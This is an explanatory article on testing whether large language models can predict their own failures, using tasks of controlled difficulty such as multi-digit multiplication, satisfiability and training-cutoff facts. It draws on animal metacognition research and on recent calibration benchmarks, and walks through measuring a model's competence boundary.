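# Testing whether AI models know when they will fail, using tasks of verified difficulty

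## What it means for a model to know when it will fail

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, give wrong answers in the same fluent prose as right ones. Researchers have therefore asked whether a model can predict which tasks it will fail. They ask the model how likely it is to succeed at each task, let it try, and compare the stated chances with how often it succeeds. In one version, the researcher sets the difficulty of each task when creating it, for instance by choosing how many digits the numbers in a multiplication problem have. The researcher can then find the difficulty at which the model starts to fail and check whether its predicted chance of success drops at the same point.

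The question matters in practice because models increasingly work as agents on long, multi-step tasks. An agent has to know what it does not know and when to verify information, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, and it has to recognise when the task is finished.

Here, a model knows when it will fail if it predicts a low chance of success on the tasks it fails and a high chance on the tasks it completes. This definition doesn't imply awareness, and it leaves open how the model makes the prediction. The model might draw on some internal sign of its own ability, or it might just recognise questions that look hard. Most of the effort in testing goes into distinguishing these two possibilities.

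### Monitoring and control

Psychologists use the word metacognition for judging or steering one's own thinking. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes it as a loop of monitoring, which is judging one's own performance, and control, which is acting on that judgement. The scheme goes back to *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990), which separates an object level, where the remembering or calculating happens, from a meta level that holds a simplified picture of it. Information flows up to the meta level in monitoring and back down in control.

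A language model is monitoring when it estimates that it has a 30% chance of multiplying two numbers correctly, and it is exercising control when it uses a calculator because of that estimate. A model might estimate its chances well but attempt every task anyway. It might also refuse a whole class of tasks without estimating its chances, because its makers trained it to be cautious. A good score on either monitoring or control is therefore weak evidence about the other.

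Papers on language models use the term loosely. Liu and colleagues find no agreed definition, and many papers apply the word to a model that merely rereads and revises its own output. *Agentic Large Language Models* addresses this by asking, for each finding, what the model monitors, how the researchers know, and whether the result controls what the model does next. In the tests described here, the model monitors its own chance of success, and researchers compare its estimates with measured success. Most of these tests don't examine whether the estimates control what the model does next.

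The timing of the judgement also matters. Nelson and Narens distinguished retrospective judgements, such as confidence in an answer already given, from prospective ones about performance still to come. An advance prediction is the model's estimate of success before it attempts the task. Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, ask for confidence before the answer, because a model that had already written an answer could rate it by checking it instead of judging its own knowledge. In multiplication, for example, anyone can see whether a written product has a possible last digit and is about the right size, but those checks reveal little about whether one could have forecast the result.

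Yax and colleagues asked ten models with publicly available weights to state their chance of answering factual and arithmetic multiple-choice questions correctly, then compared each stated chance with the probability the model gave to the correct option. Before the models were trained for this task, the average correlation was only 0.04, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one. The correlation rose to 0.73 after the researchers trained the models to predict their own accuracy and read the predictions from the models' internal activity instead of their words. All ten models were small enough to run on a single graphics processor, so the 0.04 figure is a poor guide to the largest models.

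The probability a model states can be useful even if it doesn't faithfully report anything inside the model. Nelson and Narens took this view of people's reports about their own memory. They compared introspection to a telescope, which an early astronomer would have trusted but an optician would study for its distortions. The report is a form of behaviour, and researchers have to find out what it correlates with.

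### Errors of level and errors of order

A model's predictions of its own success can go wrong in two ways. They can be too high or too low on average, which *How to measure metacognition*, a methods paper from psychology, calls bias. They can also fail to separate the tasks the model will get right from those it will get wrong, which the paper calls a lack of sensitivity. It warns that studies often conflate the two.

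| Problem | Predicted chance of success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 34 × 7 | 0.95 | right |
| 581 × 46 | 0.90 | wrong |
| 72 × 39 | 0.80 | right |
| 6,204 × 8,713 | 0.75 | wrong |

The model's average prediction was 0.85, but it got half the problems right. Overconfidence is the average prediction minus the actual success rate, when that difference is positive, so here it is 0.35. People make the same error. Nelson and Narens describe an experiment in which they told participants to study each item until they were sure they would recall it perfectly. The participants later recalled 49% of the items.

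The usual measure of errors of order is AUROC, the "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the chance that a randomly chosen success got a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure. The table has two successes and two failures, which makes four pairs. The success at 0.95 is above both failures. The success at 0.80 is above the failure at 0.75 but below the one at 0.90. Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5.

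Subtracting 0.35 from every prediction removes the overconfidence but leaves the AUROC at 0.75, because the order of the predictions stays the same. A model that answered 0.5 to everything would also show no overconfidence on these four items, but its AUROC would be 0.5 (ties count as half), and its predictions would be useless for deciding which problems to hand to a calculator.

### The competence boundary

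To test predictions of failure, a researcher needs tasks that the model fails for a reason the researcher controls. Multiplication is a convenient example. The problem generator in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) produces multiplication problems with numbers of 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 15 digits. The school method takes 16 single-digit products for two four-digit numbers and 225 for two fifteen-digit numbers, so the work grows faster than the digit count. The digit count is a difficulty parameter, a number set when the task is made that makes the task harder as it rises. The generator can produce as many new problems as needed at each digit count.

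A model's pass rate is the share of attempts it gets right on one problem or at one level of difficulty. The pass rate may be close to 100% on problems with short numbers and close to zero when the numbers are long enough. The competence boundary is the range of difficulty over which the pass rate falls from near 100% to near zero.

The boundary is a range because accuracy rarely drops all at once. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) summarises earlier work in which accuracy fell quickly as the numbers lengthened, while small changes to the numbers could turn a right answer into a wrong one even with randomness in the output switched off. Two problems of equal length can therefore fall on different sides of the boundary. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, on long additions. All of them did poorly as the numbers grew, but performance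 did not always worsen with each added digit. One frequent mistake, shifting one number sideways against the other, often came and went at regular intervals of length, perhaps because the models read digits in chunks. Researchers therefore cannot locate a given model's boundary from the digit count alone. They have to measure it, and measure again for each newer model.

A model can get part of a calculation right and still give a wrong answer. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested several small models on 16,991 multiplication problems. In small Qwen models, wrong digits towards the right-hand end of the answer were usually odd or even as they should be, while wrong digits further left tended to be off by one. Where a model starts to fail therefore depends on what counts as success, and in arithmetic the natural choice is the exact answer.

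### The logic of the test

The test combines the difficulty the researcher set, the success the researcher measured, and the prediction the model gave. *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* (Hampton, 2009), a review, lists what any laboratory demonstration of metacognition requires. The experimenter must score a primary behaviour on which performance varies, infer monitoring or control from a second behaviour, and check whether the two are correlated. Hampton adds that this check is most powerful when the experimenter manipulates what the subject knows and can therefore be confident about what it knows. Graded tasks come close to this for a language model, with its answer as the primary behaviour and its stated chance of success as the second.

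Whether a model's predictions track difficulty is a separate question from whether they track its success. Suppose a model's pass rate collapses between four and six digits, while its predictions fall gradually from 95% at one digit to 40% at fifteen. The predictions correctly fall as difficulty rises, but comparing them with the measured pass rate shows that they give almost no information about where the model fails and are badly overconfident at eight digits. Comparing them with difficulty alone would miss both problems.

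### Animals that could decline a trial

The design comes from comparative psychology, whose subjects cannot state a probability. The experimenters gave them a way to skip a trial instead.

J. David Smith and colleagues published the first such study, on a bottlenose dolphin named Natua, in 1995. *The Cognitive Architecture of Uncertainty* (Smith, Jackson and Church, 2019) describes it. Natua heard a tone and made one response if it was at 2,100 hertz and another if it was anywhere from 1,200 to 2,099. The closer a low tone came to 2,100, the harder the choice. A third response let him skip the trial and move on to an easy one. He could tell the tones apart up to about 2,080 hertz, and he skipped most often just above that limit, near 2,085. On hard trials he also swam slowly or waggled his head. Observers who did not know the pitch rated this hesitation, and their ratings rose and fell with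 pitch in the same pattern as his skips. Human volunteers given the same kind of task behaved much as he did.

Natua chose whether to skip a problem after it had been presented. In a 2001 experiment, Hampton had rhesus monkeys choose before they saw the test. Each monkey saw a picture and, after a delay, had to pick it out from a set of four, with a new set each day. Before the four pictures appeared, the monkey could accept the test, which earned a peanut for a correct choice and nothing for a wrong one, or decline it and receive a less attractive food pellet for certain. The monkeys were more accurate on tests they had accepted than on trials where they could not decline, and they declined more often after longer delays. On trials where Hampton showed no picture to remember, they overwhelmingly declined.

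These results met the standard of the time, which Crystal and Foote's *Metacognition in animals* traces to a 1999 paper by Inman and Shettleworth. Under that standard, an animal should decline tests more often as the task gets harder. It should also be more accurate on tests it chooses to take than on tests it must take, and this difference should grow as the task gets harder. The second requirement rules out random skipping, which would not change accuracy on the remaining tests.

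### The objection, and its return

In the dolphin experiment, the hard trials always used tones just below 2,100 hertz. Natua might have learned that these tones seldom earned a reward and skipped them for that reason, as an animal learns to avoid a food that made it ill, without judging his own state. Hampton proposed testing this by moving the task to a new range, with 3,100 hertz as the high tone. An animal that monitors its own uncertainty should skip the hard trials in the new range from the start, while one that avoids particular tones would have to learn which new ones to avoid.

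Smith and colleagues reply that the tones Natua skipped most were about a ninth of a semitone from the standard, too close for any known auditory system to treat as a separate class of sound. That is a fair answer to the idea that he had learned a third category, but a weaker one to the model that Crystal and Foote discuss, which needs no third category. In this model, each of the two main responses is strong for tones that are easy to classify and weakens towards the middle, while the tendency to skip is low and the same for all tones. The animal makes whichever response is strongest, so it skips near the threshold, where both main responses are weaker than the tendency to skip. Simulations of the model reproduce both parts of the 1999 standard. Crystal and Foote extend it to Hampton's monkeys by replacing the tone with a fading memory.

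The dispute has since cooled. Smith and colleagues write that it has "largely evaporated", though Smith ran the dolphin study and so is not neutral. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, a later review by other researchers, reports strong evidence that rhesus monkeys accurately monitor some of their memories.

Two objections are mixed up in this debate. Crystal and Foote doubt that acting on a weak memory amounts to judging that the memory is weak. Behaviour may never settle that question, but someone who only wants reliable predictions can leave it open. Hampton's distinction between private and public mechanisms matters more in practice. If a colleague asks whether you remember the title of B. F. Skinner's first book, you have to search your memory, which nobody else can do for you. If a friend asks whether you could answer a six-year-old's question about psychology, you can reply from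 what everyone knows about you and about six-year-olds, and the friend could have guessed just as well. Predictions based on a public cue go wrong as soon as the cue no longer indicates difficulty.

Nearly the same objection applies to language models. The number of digits in a multiplication problem, like pitch in the dolphin's task, determines the difficulty and is easy to observe. A model could predict failure on fifteen-digit numbers because they are long, or because its training text included remarks that language models are bad at long arithmetic. Length is a surface feature, meaning that a model can read it from the question without solving the problem, so a fair test needs controls that look alike but differ in difficulty.

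There is evidence that models rely on such cues. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) adapted the animal experiments to 17 language models by letting them pass questions to a teammate. With cues such as topic and question length controlled for, the correlation between whether a model had earlier answered a question correctly and whether it chose to answer rather than pass never exceeded about 0.3. The cues often predicted that choice at least as well as earlier correctness did, and they sometimes misled the models. For example, several models passed more often on questions that called for a number, although they did better than average on those.

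A cue can also come from the subject's own behaviour. Hampton noted that an animal might learn to decline whenever it hesitates, since hesitation goes with errors. Yax and colleagues found something similar in their trained models. On medical questions from topics outside the training set, one model's predictions of success correlated at 0.94 with the consistency of its answers and at 0.81 with their accuracy. Consistency is usually a good guide to accuracy, but it fails when a model reliably picks the same wrong option. On many such questions, the model predicted a high chance of success.

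## Choosing tasks whose difficulty is fixed in advance

The model in the medical example repeatedly gave the same wrong answers with confidence. The researchers found the errors because they had an answer key that was independent of the model. Every test of self-prediction needs such an independent record, called ground truth. The four main sources are existing benchmarks, questions that nobody can answer, human ratings of difficulty, and generated tasks with a difficulty parameter. They differ in how much the tester knows before the model answers.

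| Source of ground truth | Known before the model answers | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed benchmark | The answer key | Which questions this model fails, and why |
| Unanswerable questions | That any straight answer is wrong | Where the model's ability ends on questions that do have answers |
| Human difficulty ratings | The answer key, and how hard people find each question | Whether the model finds the same questions hard |
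| Graded task family | The answer, and how much work it takes | The level at which this model begins to fail |

### Benchmarks and purpose-built batteries

The simplest method is to ask the model to predict its success on each question in a benchmark, then check which ones it gets right. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reports that in such a test, every model overestimated its success rate. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) describes a variant with 1,000 questions from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Each model sorted groups of four questions from easiest to hardest for itself. The researchers compared that order with whether the model later answered correctly and how much text it used.

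Such questions vary in topic, length and wording all at once. A model could make fairly accurate predictions by predicting failure on abstract algebra and success on geography, simply because algebra is hard. If its predictions are poor, the tester can't tell which of the differences caused the errors.

In 2026, two researchers each built a test battery specifically for self-knowledge. The larger, Wang's *MIRROR* (2026), tested 16 models on 5,000 multiple-choice questions from eight domains, including arithmetic, spatial reasoning and social situations. Wang looked for signs of self-knowledge in five kinds of behaviour. A model could bet between 1 and 10 points on its answer, skip a question for a guaranteed point, choose between a harder and an easier question, or call on a tool or a human reviewer. In the fifth version, the model answered freely and Wang counted its hedges.

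In a separate experiment, Wang asked models, before they attempted tasks combining two domains, how confident they were that they would answer correctly. On 112 such tasks, every model had a mean confidence above 73% but an accuracy below 54%.

The best-known result in *MIRROR* comes from testing how models use information about their own abilities. Wang gave models 597 two-part tasks and counted confident failures, meaning parts in a model's weaker domains that it attempted on its own and got wrong. The rate was 60.0% when the models had no information about their abilities and 60.5% when they saw their own scores. Instructions on how to use the scores lowered it to 51.4%. When an outside program used the scores to decide which parts the model could attempt, the rate fell to 14.3%. Much of that last drop follows from the definition, because the program hands weak-domain work to people or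 tools, and work handed over never counts as a failure. Assuming those people and tools were correct about half the time, as they were in one check, Wang estimated that the share of tasks the whole system got right rose from 37% to 47%, a real but much smaller improvement.

The ground truth is less reliable than the size of the battery suggests. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the questions, and a question stayed in if at least two of three checking models agreed on its answer. Another model labelled the questions easy, medium or hard. If the checkers share a misconception, the question enters the battery with a wrong answer key. Questions that divide the checkers drop out, although these would be the most revealing in a test of self-knowledge. One author checked 420 labels by hand and found one genuine error, which is reassuring, but only 50 of those labels came from the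 experiment that used the main question bank.

The "MIRROR gap" compares a model's accuracy when betting with its accuracy when answering freely. Neither accuracy measures confidence, and the gap can't be negative because its formula uses absolute differences, so Wang's interpretation of the positive gap in all 16 models as overconfidence should be treated with caution. The results do show that success depends on the format as well as the question. Llama 3.3 70B got 50% of the questions right in free answers and 77% when it had to bet, so a tester should compare a model's predictions with attempts made in the same format.

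*The Metacognitive Probe* (Oliveira, 2026) is smaller and more diagnostic. Eight models each answered 78 items across five tasks, and 69 people answered a 30-item selection. The leaderboard has 15 slots, ten of which hold repeat runs of the five tasks. In two of the tasks, the model answers a factual question and states its confidence in the same reply, so it is judging an answer it has already given. In a third, it decides whether a question is answerable. In the other two, it looks for errors in someone else's reasoning and gives no confidence rating.

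Oliveira's main finding is that Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best score of eight models on one set of questions and the worst on another. On 24 questions with numerical answers, its confidence rose and fell with its accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.55), and it scored 88 out of 100. On 12 other factual questions, it scored 41. It gave a confidence of 100 on eleven of them and 95 on the other, but got only eight right. A system that called in a human whenever confidence fell below 80 would have caught none of these mistakes.

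The raw replies clearly show the flat confidence, but part of the 47-point gap comes from the scoring. Oliveira deducted points for unvarying confidence, using thresholds chosen after seeing the data. Without the deductions, Flash scores 60 on the second task and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores 88. The correlation on the first task is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.14 to 0.80. None of the five tasks met the study's own standard for agreement among human raters. A single marking error matters in a set of twelve questions, and the scoring program marked Flash wrong for including a middle initial when it correctly named the three winners of the 1998 Nobel Prize in Physics.

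### Questions nobody can answer

Some testers avoid having to measure success by asking questions that can't be answered, such as what the largest prime number is or how many steps Julius Caesar took on the day he died. The tester knows the outcome without running the model, because any direct answer is wrong. But every model's pass rate is zero, so these questions can't show where a model's competence ends. A model can also learn to recognize trick questions without learning anything about its own limits.

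*MIRROR* includes a similar set, with 110 flawed premises and 110 sound ones. Ten of the 16 models flagged every flawed premise, and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged none. Wang's detection score counts only the flawed items, so a model that flagged every premise would also get full marks. DeepSeek-R1 was better at recognising its own limits than at spotting bad questions. It had the lowest rate of confident failures in its weak domains but caught only 13% of the flawed premises.

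Oliveira's task on the limits of knowledge has a related problem. One item asks whether the model can say how many times more stars there are in the observable universe than grains of sand on Earth's beaches. The answer key records whether the question is answerable in general, and the model earns a point for agreeing with the key even if it could not have produced a good estimate. Oliveira found that six of the ten items barely distinguished strong respondents from weak ones, and left the task out of the main claims.

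### Questions that people find hard

Testers can use difficulty ratings from exam boards, which measure difficulty by giving questions to students. But difficulty depends on who is answering, so *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) distinguishes human difficulty from a model's expected success rate, the probability that an answer sampled from that model will be correct. Testers estimate this probability with a pass rate, and human difficulty predicts it poorly.

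Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, compared how difficult questions were for students and for 21 models. They used 667 questions from the US medical licensing exam, each tried by over 300 medical students, along with 793 English reading questions and 2,723 questions from the SAT, the American college admission test. On the medical questions, the rank correlation between student and model difficulty was only 0.13. Over 90% of the models solved 70% of the third that students found hardest. The correlation was highest in SAT mathematics, at 0.39.

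The study is better known for finding that when each model rated the difficulty of every question, its ratings were barely higher on the ones it got wrong. The AUROC was about 0.55 for most models, where guessing would give 0.5. GPT-5 did best, averaging 0.67 and reaching 0.73 on the English reading questions. Li and colleagues conclude that models can't predict their own limitations.

The design doesn't support such a broad conclusion. The models were given the correct answer and asked to rate how hard students would find each question. A model could judge difficulty for students perfectly and still score near 0.5 if its own errors fell on different questions. The strongest models also made few errors. GPT-5 answered 97.6% of the SAT reading questions correctly, which left only about 32 errors in 1,338 questions for testing its ratings. The result does show that a model's rating of human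 difficulty is a poor substitute for a prediction of its own success.

### Requirements for a graded family

A graded family is a set of tasks of the same kind that a program can generate at a chosen difficulty. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes several, each with parameters that control its complexity. The designers intended the tasks to be easy but tedious for people. At high enough settings, the leading models of the time could no longer solve them. A family needs four properties to be useful for testing self-prediction.

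Tasks must get harder for the model under test as the parameter rises, and confirming this takes an experiment. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports such a check on tasks in 18 simulated environments, designed at three levels of difficulty. Without tools, six models solved an average of 69.4% of the easy tasks, 54.4% of the medium ones and 15.5% of the hard ones. All six did worse at each higher level. The smallest model solved only 37% of the easy tasks, a smaller share than any of the others solved of the medium ones. Even when the levels are in the right order, how hard each one is for a particular model still has to be measured.

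A computer must be able to check the answers. Exact numbers are ideal, since no rater has to decide whether a middle initial counts.

The supply of new problems should also be practically unlimited, because locating the boundary uses up many of them and testing the predictions requires held-out ones. New problems also reduce the chance that the model has seen the answers in training, but *DoubtBench* (2026) points out that they do not make a result robust to wording. It rewrites each of 330 generated problems in two further styles, one more structured and one set in a short scenario, and still counts them as 330 problems. Rewording one problem many times gives a tester little information about how the model will do on the next.

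Finally, the solution method should stay the same at every level, so that a higher level only requires more of the same work. A school test that moves from fractions to calculus gets harder, but a student may fail the last questions because they never learned calculus. The pass rate would then fall for a reason unrelated to the difficulty parameter, and a model could predict the fall by recognising an integral sign.

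### Multiplication, satisfiability and counting

Multiplication meets these requirements for most sizes of number. Each extra digit adds more of the same work, there are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers, and a computer can calculate every product exactly. But single-digit numbers, excluding zero, form only 81 ordered pairs. A model can recall these products from the times table without calculating, so a tester should start with longer numbers.

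Digit count is still an imperfect measure of work. For example, 4,000 × 2,000 has four-digit numbers but takes almost no effort. The problem generator can exclude zeros, or at least record them, and can also record the number of carries. The tester also has to turn off calculators and code execution, because with them an eight-digit problem would be about as easy as a two-digit one.

Satisfiability problems come from logic. They give a list of conditions on variables that can each be true or false, and ask for values that meet all the conditions at once. Take these three:

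- A is true or B is true.
- A is false or C is true.
- B is false or C is false.

If A is true, then C must be true to meet the second condition, and B must be false to meet the third. These values satisfy all three conditions. Three variables allow only 8 combinations, but each extra variable doubles the number, and 20 variables allow over a million. A computer can check a proposed solution by putting the values in, and a solver can establish whether any solution exists. Asking for the values is better than asking for a yes or no, because a yes-or-no guess would be right about half the time.

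The number of variables is a better difficulty parameter than the number of conditions. Problems with few conditions are easy because almost any values satisfy them, and problems with very many are easy because a contradiction soon appears. For random problems with three variables in each condition, standard solvers have the most trouble at around 4.3 conditions per variable. A tester can hold that ratio fixed and add variables. Language models may not struggle in the same places as solvers, so the tester also needs to check that this makes the problems harder for them. *Failing to Explore* (2026) makes MaxSatSearch, an interactive relative of the task, harder by adding variables to a key condition, and confirms that a baseline earns lower rewards at the harder settings.

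For models that accept images, a program can draw a chosen number of circles on a blank background, and the model is asked how many there are. The correct count is known because the program placed the circles, so nobody has to label the images. The question is worded the same at every level, so its length gives no cue to difficulty, although a crowded picture does. The main risk is that other things change with the count, such as size and crowding if the circles shrink or overlap to fit the frame. The model's method might also change, just as people recognise up to about four objects at a glance but have to count larger groups. The range of answers should be wide, because a random guess between 1 and 5 is right one time in five.

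### Time as a scale of difficulty

A model's training data ends at a date called its training cutoff. The model may know about events before the cutoff but can only guess about later ones. Questions about earlier and later events can be of the same kind and length, so an event's date relative to the cutoff provides a scale of difficulty that has little to do with how complicated the question is.

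*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) gives evidence that forecasts get worse after a model's cutoff because of the model and not the questions. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, so lower is better. The models averaged 0.11 on questions from before their cutoffs and 0.24 on later ones, while human forecasters scored almost the same on both, 0.232 and 0.243. Scores worsened in September 2024 for GPT-5.1 and in January 2025 for DeepSeek-V3.2. If later events had been harder to forecast, both models should have worsened at the same time.

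A tester can't rely on the developer's stated cutoff alone to determine what a model knows. Developers publish these dates to warn users about stale information, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes that a model's knowledge may extend a few months past the stated date. *FutureBench* (2026) uses dates only to sort 3,629 items into an earlier and a later group, then tests which questions each model can answer without supporting text.

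Another problem is that models can guess correctly. In an example from *LLMLagBench* (2025), a model with no information about a tennis semi-final still has a 50% chance of naming the winner. Models also differ in how often they refuse rather than guess. On questions about events after the cutoffs that *LLMLagBench* detected, refusal rates ranged from 13% to 99%.

*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces FinDendro, the training-cutoff benchmark that comes closest to testing self-knowledge. It consists of 2,226 dated facts about the American economy from 1999 to 2026: monthly economic figures, share prices and the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. For the numerical facts, a model chooses among four values spaced about one typical monthly change apart. In another version, it chooses both a value and a statement that it does or doesn't know the answer.

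The researchers adjusted the scoring for facts that a model could get right without knowing them. Repeating the previous month's figure would have been correct for 47% of the numerical facts, so they left those out of the knowledge score. The Federal Reserve left rates unchanged in 78% of months, so the researchers averaged the separate accuracies for rises, cuts and no change. A model that always answered "unchanged" would then score only a third. After these controls, guessing would score about 27%.

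GPT-5 chose correctly on 76% of the 1,340 facts that remained, but it claimed to know only 38% of the full set. It was right on 95% of the facts it claimed to know and 61% of those it claimed not to know. Llama 3.3 70B instead overstated its knowledge. Its accuracy fell to chance on facts from after mid-2021, but it kept claiming to know facts from as late as early 2023, seven quarters later. Its developer's stated cutoff was December 2023.

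Llama's result is stronger evidence of poor self-knowledge than GPT-5's. Someone who vaguely remembers that Intel shares stood in the mid-fifties could honestly say "I don't know the closing price" and still pick 55.51 from four options. GPT-5's record on share prices looks similar, since it chose correctly 59% of the time and claimed to know the answer 5% of the time. Whether it was underconfident depends on how sure one must be to claim to know something, which a stated probability would have made clear. Llama's late claims were wrong on any reading of "know", because it did no better than chance on those facts. Its lag also stayed at six to seven quarters when the researchers changed their thresholds, whereas GPT-4o's went from one quarter to six.

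Time is an unusual difficulty scale because accuracy can stay level for years and then drop steeply, and new items become available only as events happen. A model that has learned its own cutoff date could also predict failure from the date in the question. In FinDendro, the model makes its claim along with its answer, so the benchmark measures where a model's knowledge ends more directly than it measures whether the model can predict failure in advance.

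### Intended and realised difficulty

A task may turn out harder or easier than its designer intended. Guan, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied this in *ComponentBench*, using AI agents that operate web pages. They built 2,910 short tasks around 97 kinds of on-screen control, such as sliders and date pickers. In one task, a page shows similar tables of orders, invoices and payouts. The agent has to filter the invoices by two criteria and press the right "Apply" button.

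A language model wrote the task specifications and rated each task's intended difficulty on seven scales, including the precision it would require and the number of similar items to tell apart. The researchers then measured what they call realised difficulty by replaying a person's recorded actions on the finished page and extracting 24 features, such as target size and menu depth. Some features came from general information about the type of control, so the measurement is partly an estimate. It also describes the finished page and doesn't establish how often an agent will fail on it.

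The intended difficulty levels worked on average, with pass rates falling from 87.3% in the easiest of four tiers to 65.2% in the hardest. But the seven scales differed widely in their correlation with failure, which was 0.44 for intended precision and only 0.09 for the need to tell similar items apart. A designer who had used the second of these scales as the difficulty parameter would have produced a family of tasks that hardly got harder.

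Scores also depended on how the agent saw the page. Agents working from screenshots alone fell from 83.0% in the easiest tier to 49.5% in the hardest, while agents with a richer set of browser tools fell only from 92.8% to 80.4%. A moderately cluttered page lowered the screenshot agents' score by 14.3 percentage points, but agents that also received a text description of the page lost only 0.2 points. Crowding could have a similar effect in the circle-counting task, which is a reason to keep it constant.

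Human effort was again a poor guide to how hard a task is for agents. Guan and colleagues found nine kinds of control that took a person no more than two steps to operate but on which agents succeeded less than 60% of the time. Resizing table columns, for example, took people an average of 1.7 steps, but agents succeeded in 24.4% of attempts.

Harder problems also tend to be longer. *Too long; didn't solve* (Cabrera, Saxton-Knight and D'Arcy, 2026) measured this on 607 new mathematics problems, giving each of five models five attempts at every problem. A problem's failure rate had a rank correlation of 0.28 with its word count and 0.32 with the length of its written solution, which the models never saw. Both correlations are modest, but they may understate the general tendency because the dataset included only problems that had already defeated at least some strong models. The paper also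 cautions that length may reflect mathematical complexity rather than cause the failures.

Even a modest correlation between a problem's length and its difficulty matters for a test of self-prediction, because a model can use the length to predict whether it will fail instead of judging its own ability. The solution's length is a more promising measure of difficulty because the model isn't shown the solution, though that length depends on which solution the author wrote.

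### Compared with ordinary benchmarks

The main advantage of a graded family is that the tester knows how the questions are related. The tester can plot predictions and pass rates against digit count on the same graph and easily spot a model that is confident two digits beyond its boundary. A mixed benchmark gives an average level of overconfidence and an AUROC, but little indication of what produced them.

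Generated tasks are also easier to replace with new ones. Cabrera and colleagues obtained 607 problems that no model had seen by relying on mathematics researchers and olympiad medallists, expert review and a search for overlap with public sources. A program can generate 607 multiplication problems in a fraction of a second. New numbers protect only against memorised answers, because training on the same type of problem can still improve a model's performance.

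A third advantage is that a tester who knows the boundary can commit to a prediction before seeing the data. For example, the tester can write down how much a model with good self-knowledge should lower its estimates between four and six digits on the held-out items. This leaves less room to choose a favourable analysis afterwards. Oliveira fitted the thresholds for the flat-confidence penalties to the same eight models that the penalties were then used to rank, so readers have to allow for this when interpreting the ranking.

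The main drawback of these tasks is that results on puzzles may not carry over to real work. Wang tested whether a model's accuracy in one domain was related to its confidence on tasks that drew on that domain without naming it, and found little sign of transfer. Across 11 models, the average strength of the correlation was between 0.02 and 0.18. Gemini 2.5 Flash varied its confidence sensibly on one set of factual questions and hardly at all on another, even though the two sets were far more alike than, for example, multiplication and repairing a large computer program. Real work seldom has a single difficulty parameter, and people may disagree about whether a job was done well. Guan and colleagues made their web tasks resemble everyday software, but it is not yet known whether success on single controls predicts success on long jobs.

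A tester who cares about a particular kind of work therefore needs two sets of tasks. The first is a graded family, which can show whether a model's predictions track its successes when difficulty is controlled. The second is a smaller set drawn from the work itself, which can show whether the predictions still track successes on that work. The model attempts each task in this second set several times so that the tester can measure its pass rate.

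## Measuring where the model starts to fail

A graded family gives the tester problems and answers, but the tester still has to find the level at which a particular model begins to fail, and can't rely on the model's own estimate. In an informal test described on a web forum, Claude Opus 4.5 gave itself a 15% chance on multiplications of two 15-digit numbers and then got ten out of ten right. If its true chance on each problem had been 15%, the probability of that result would have been about six in a billion. It is unclear from the post whether the 15% referred to one problem or to all ten, and if it referred to all ten, it would imply about 83% on each. But the model also gave itself less than 1% on single problems with 9 to 14 digits, and with suitable instructions it solved all of those. The figures are rough, because the author ran each condition four times and threw out the outlier.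 Even so, the gap between the model's predictions and its results is large enough to show that a tester has to measure ability rather than assume it.

### From attempts to a boundary

The measurement goes as follows.

1. The tester generates a batch of problems at each difficulty level and computes the answers with a program.
2. The tester fixes the conditions (the prompt, the output limit, the tools and the sampling settings) and has the model attempt every problem.
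3. For each level, the tester computes the pass rate and an interval that shows how uncertain it is.
4. From the pass rates, the tester works out where success gives way to failure.
5. The tester freezes the result by writing down the boundary and the conditions before collecting any predictions.
6. The model predicts its success on held-out items from both sides of the boundary, then attempts them under the same conditions.

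The fifth step is easy to skip, but it stops the tester from fitting the boundary to the predictions. Every pass rate also depends partly on luck. If the tester picks a problem because the model happened to pass it half the time, the pass rate in a second round of attempts will usually be further from 50%, so the held-out items need their own attempts.

Here is an invented example. A model attempts 40 multiplication problems at each of six levels, once each.

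| Digits in each number | Correct out of 40 | Pass rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 1.000 | 0.91 to 1.00 |
| 3 | 40 | 1.000 | 0.91 to 1.00 |
| 4 | 38 | 0.950 | 0.83 to 0.99 |
| 5 | 27 | 0.675 | 0.52 to 0.80 |
| 6 | 9 | 0.225 | 0.12 to 0.38 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.025 | 0.00 to 0.13 |

The competence boundary runs from about four digits to seven. The tester can summarise it in one number by estimating where the pass rate crosses 50%. The pass rate is 0.675 at five digits and 0.225 at six, so a straight line between the two points crosses 50% near 5.4 digits (0.175 / 0.45 is about 0.39). Since problems have whole numbers of digits, 5.4 means only that the model passes more than half of the five-digit problems and fewer than half of the six-digit ones, and that the five-digit rate is slightly closer to 50%.

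The intervals show how uncertain this estimate is. The textbook formula for a 95% interval, the pass rate plus or minus 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), gives an interval of zero width when all 40 answers are right, as though the model could never fail. The Wilson interval avoids this by including every true pass rate reasonably compatible with the observed count. If the true pass rates at five and six digits were both at the top of their intervals, the 50% point would be near 5.7 digits, and if both were at the bottom, it would be near 5.1. Four times as many problems would roughly halve the width of the intervals. The tester should add the extra problems at five and six digits, where they affect the estimate most.

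Even a score of 40 out of 40 on the three-digit problems is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 7% (a one-sided 95% bound), since a model that fails 7.2% of them would still get 40 in a row right 5% of the time. So if the model predicted a 95% chance of success on these problems, the table would give no grounds for calling it underconfident.

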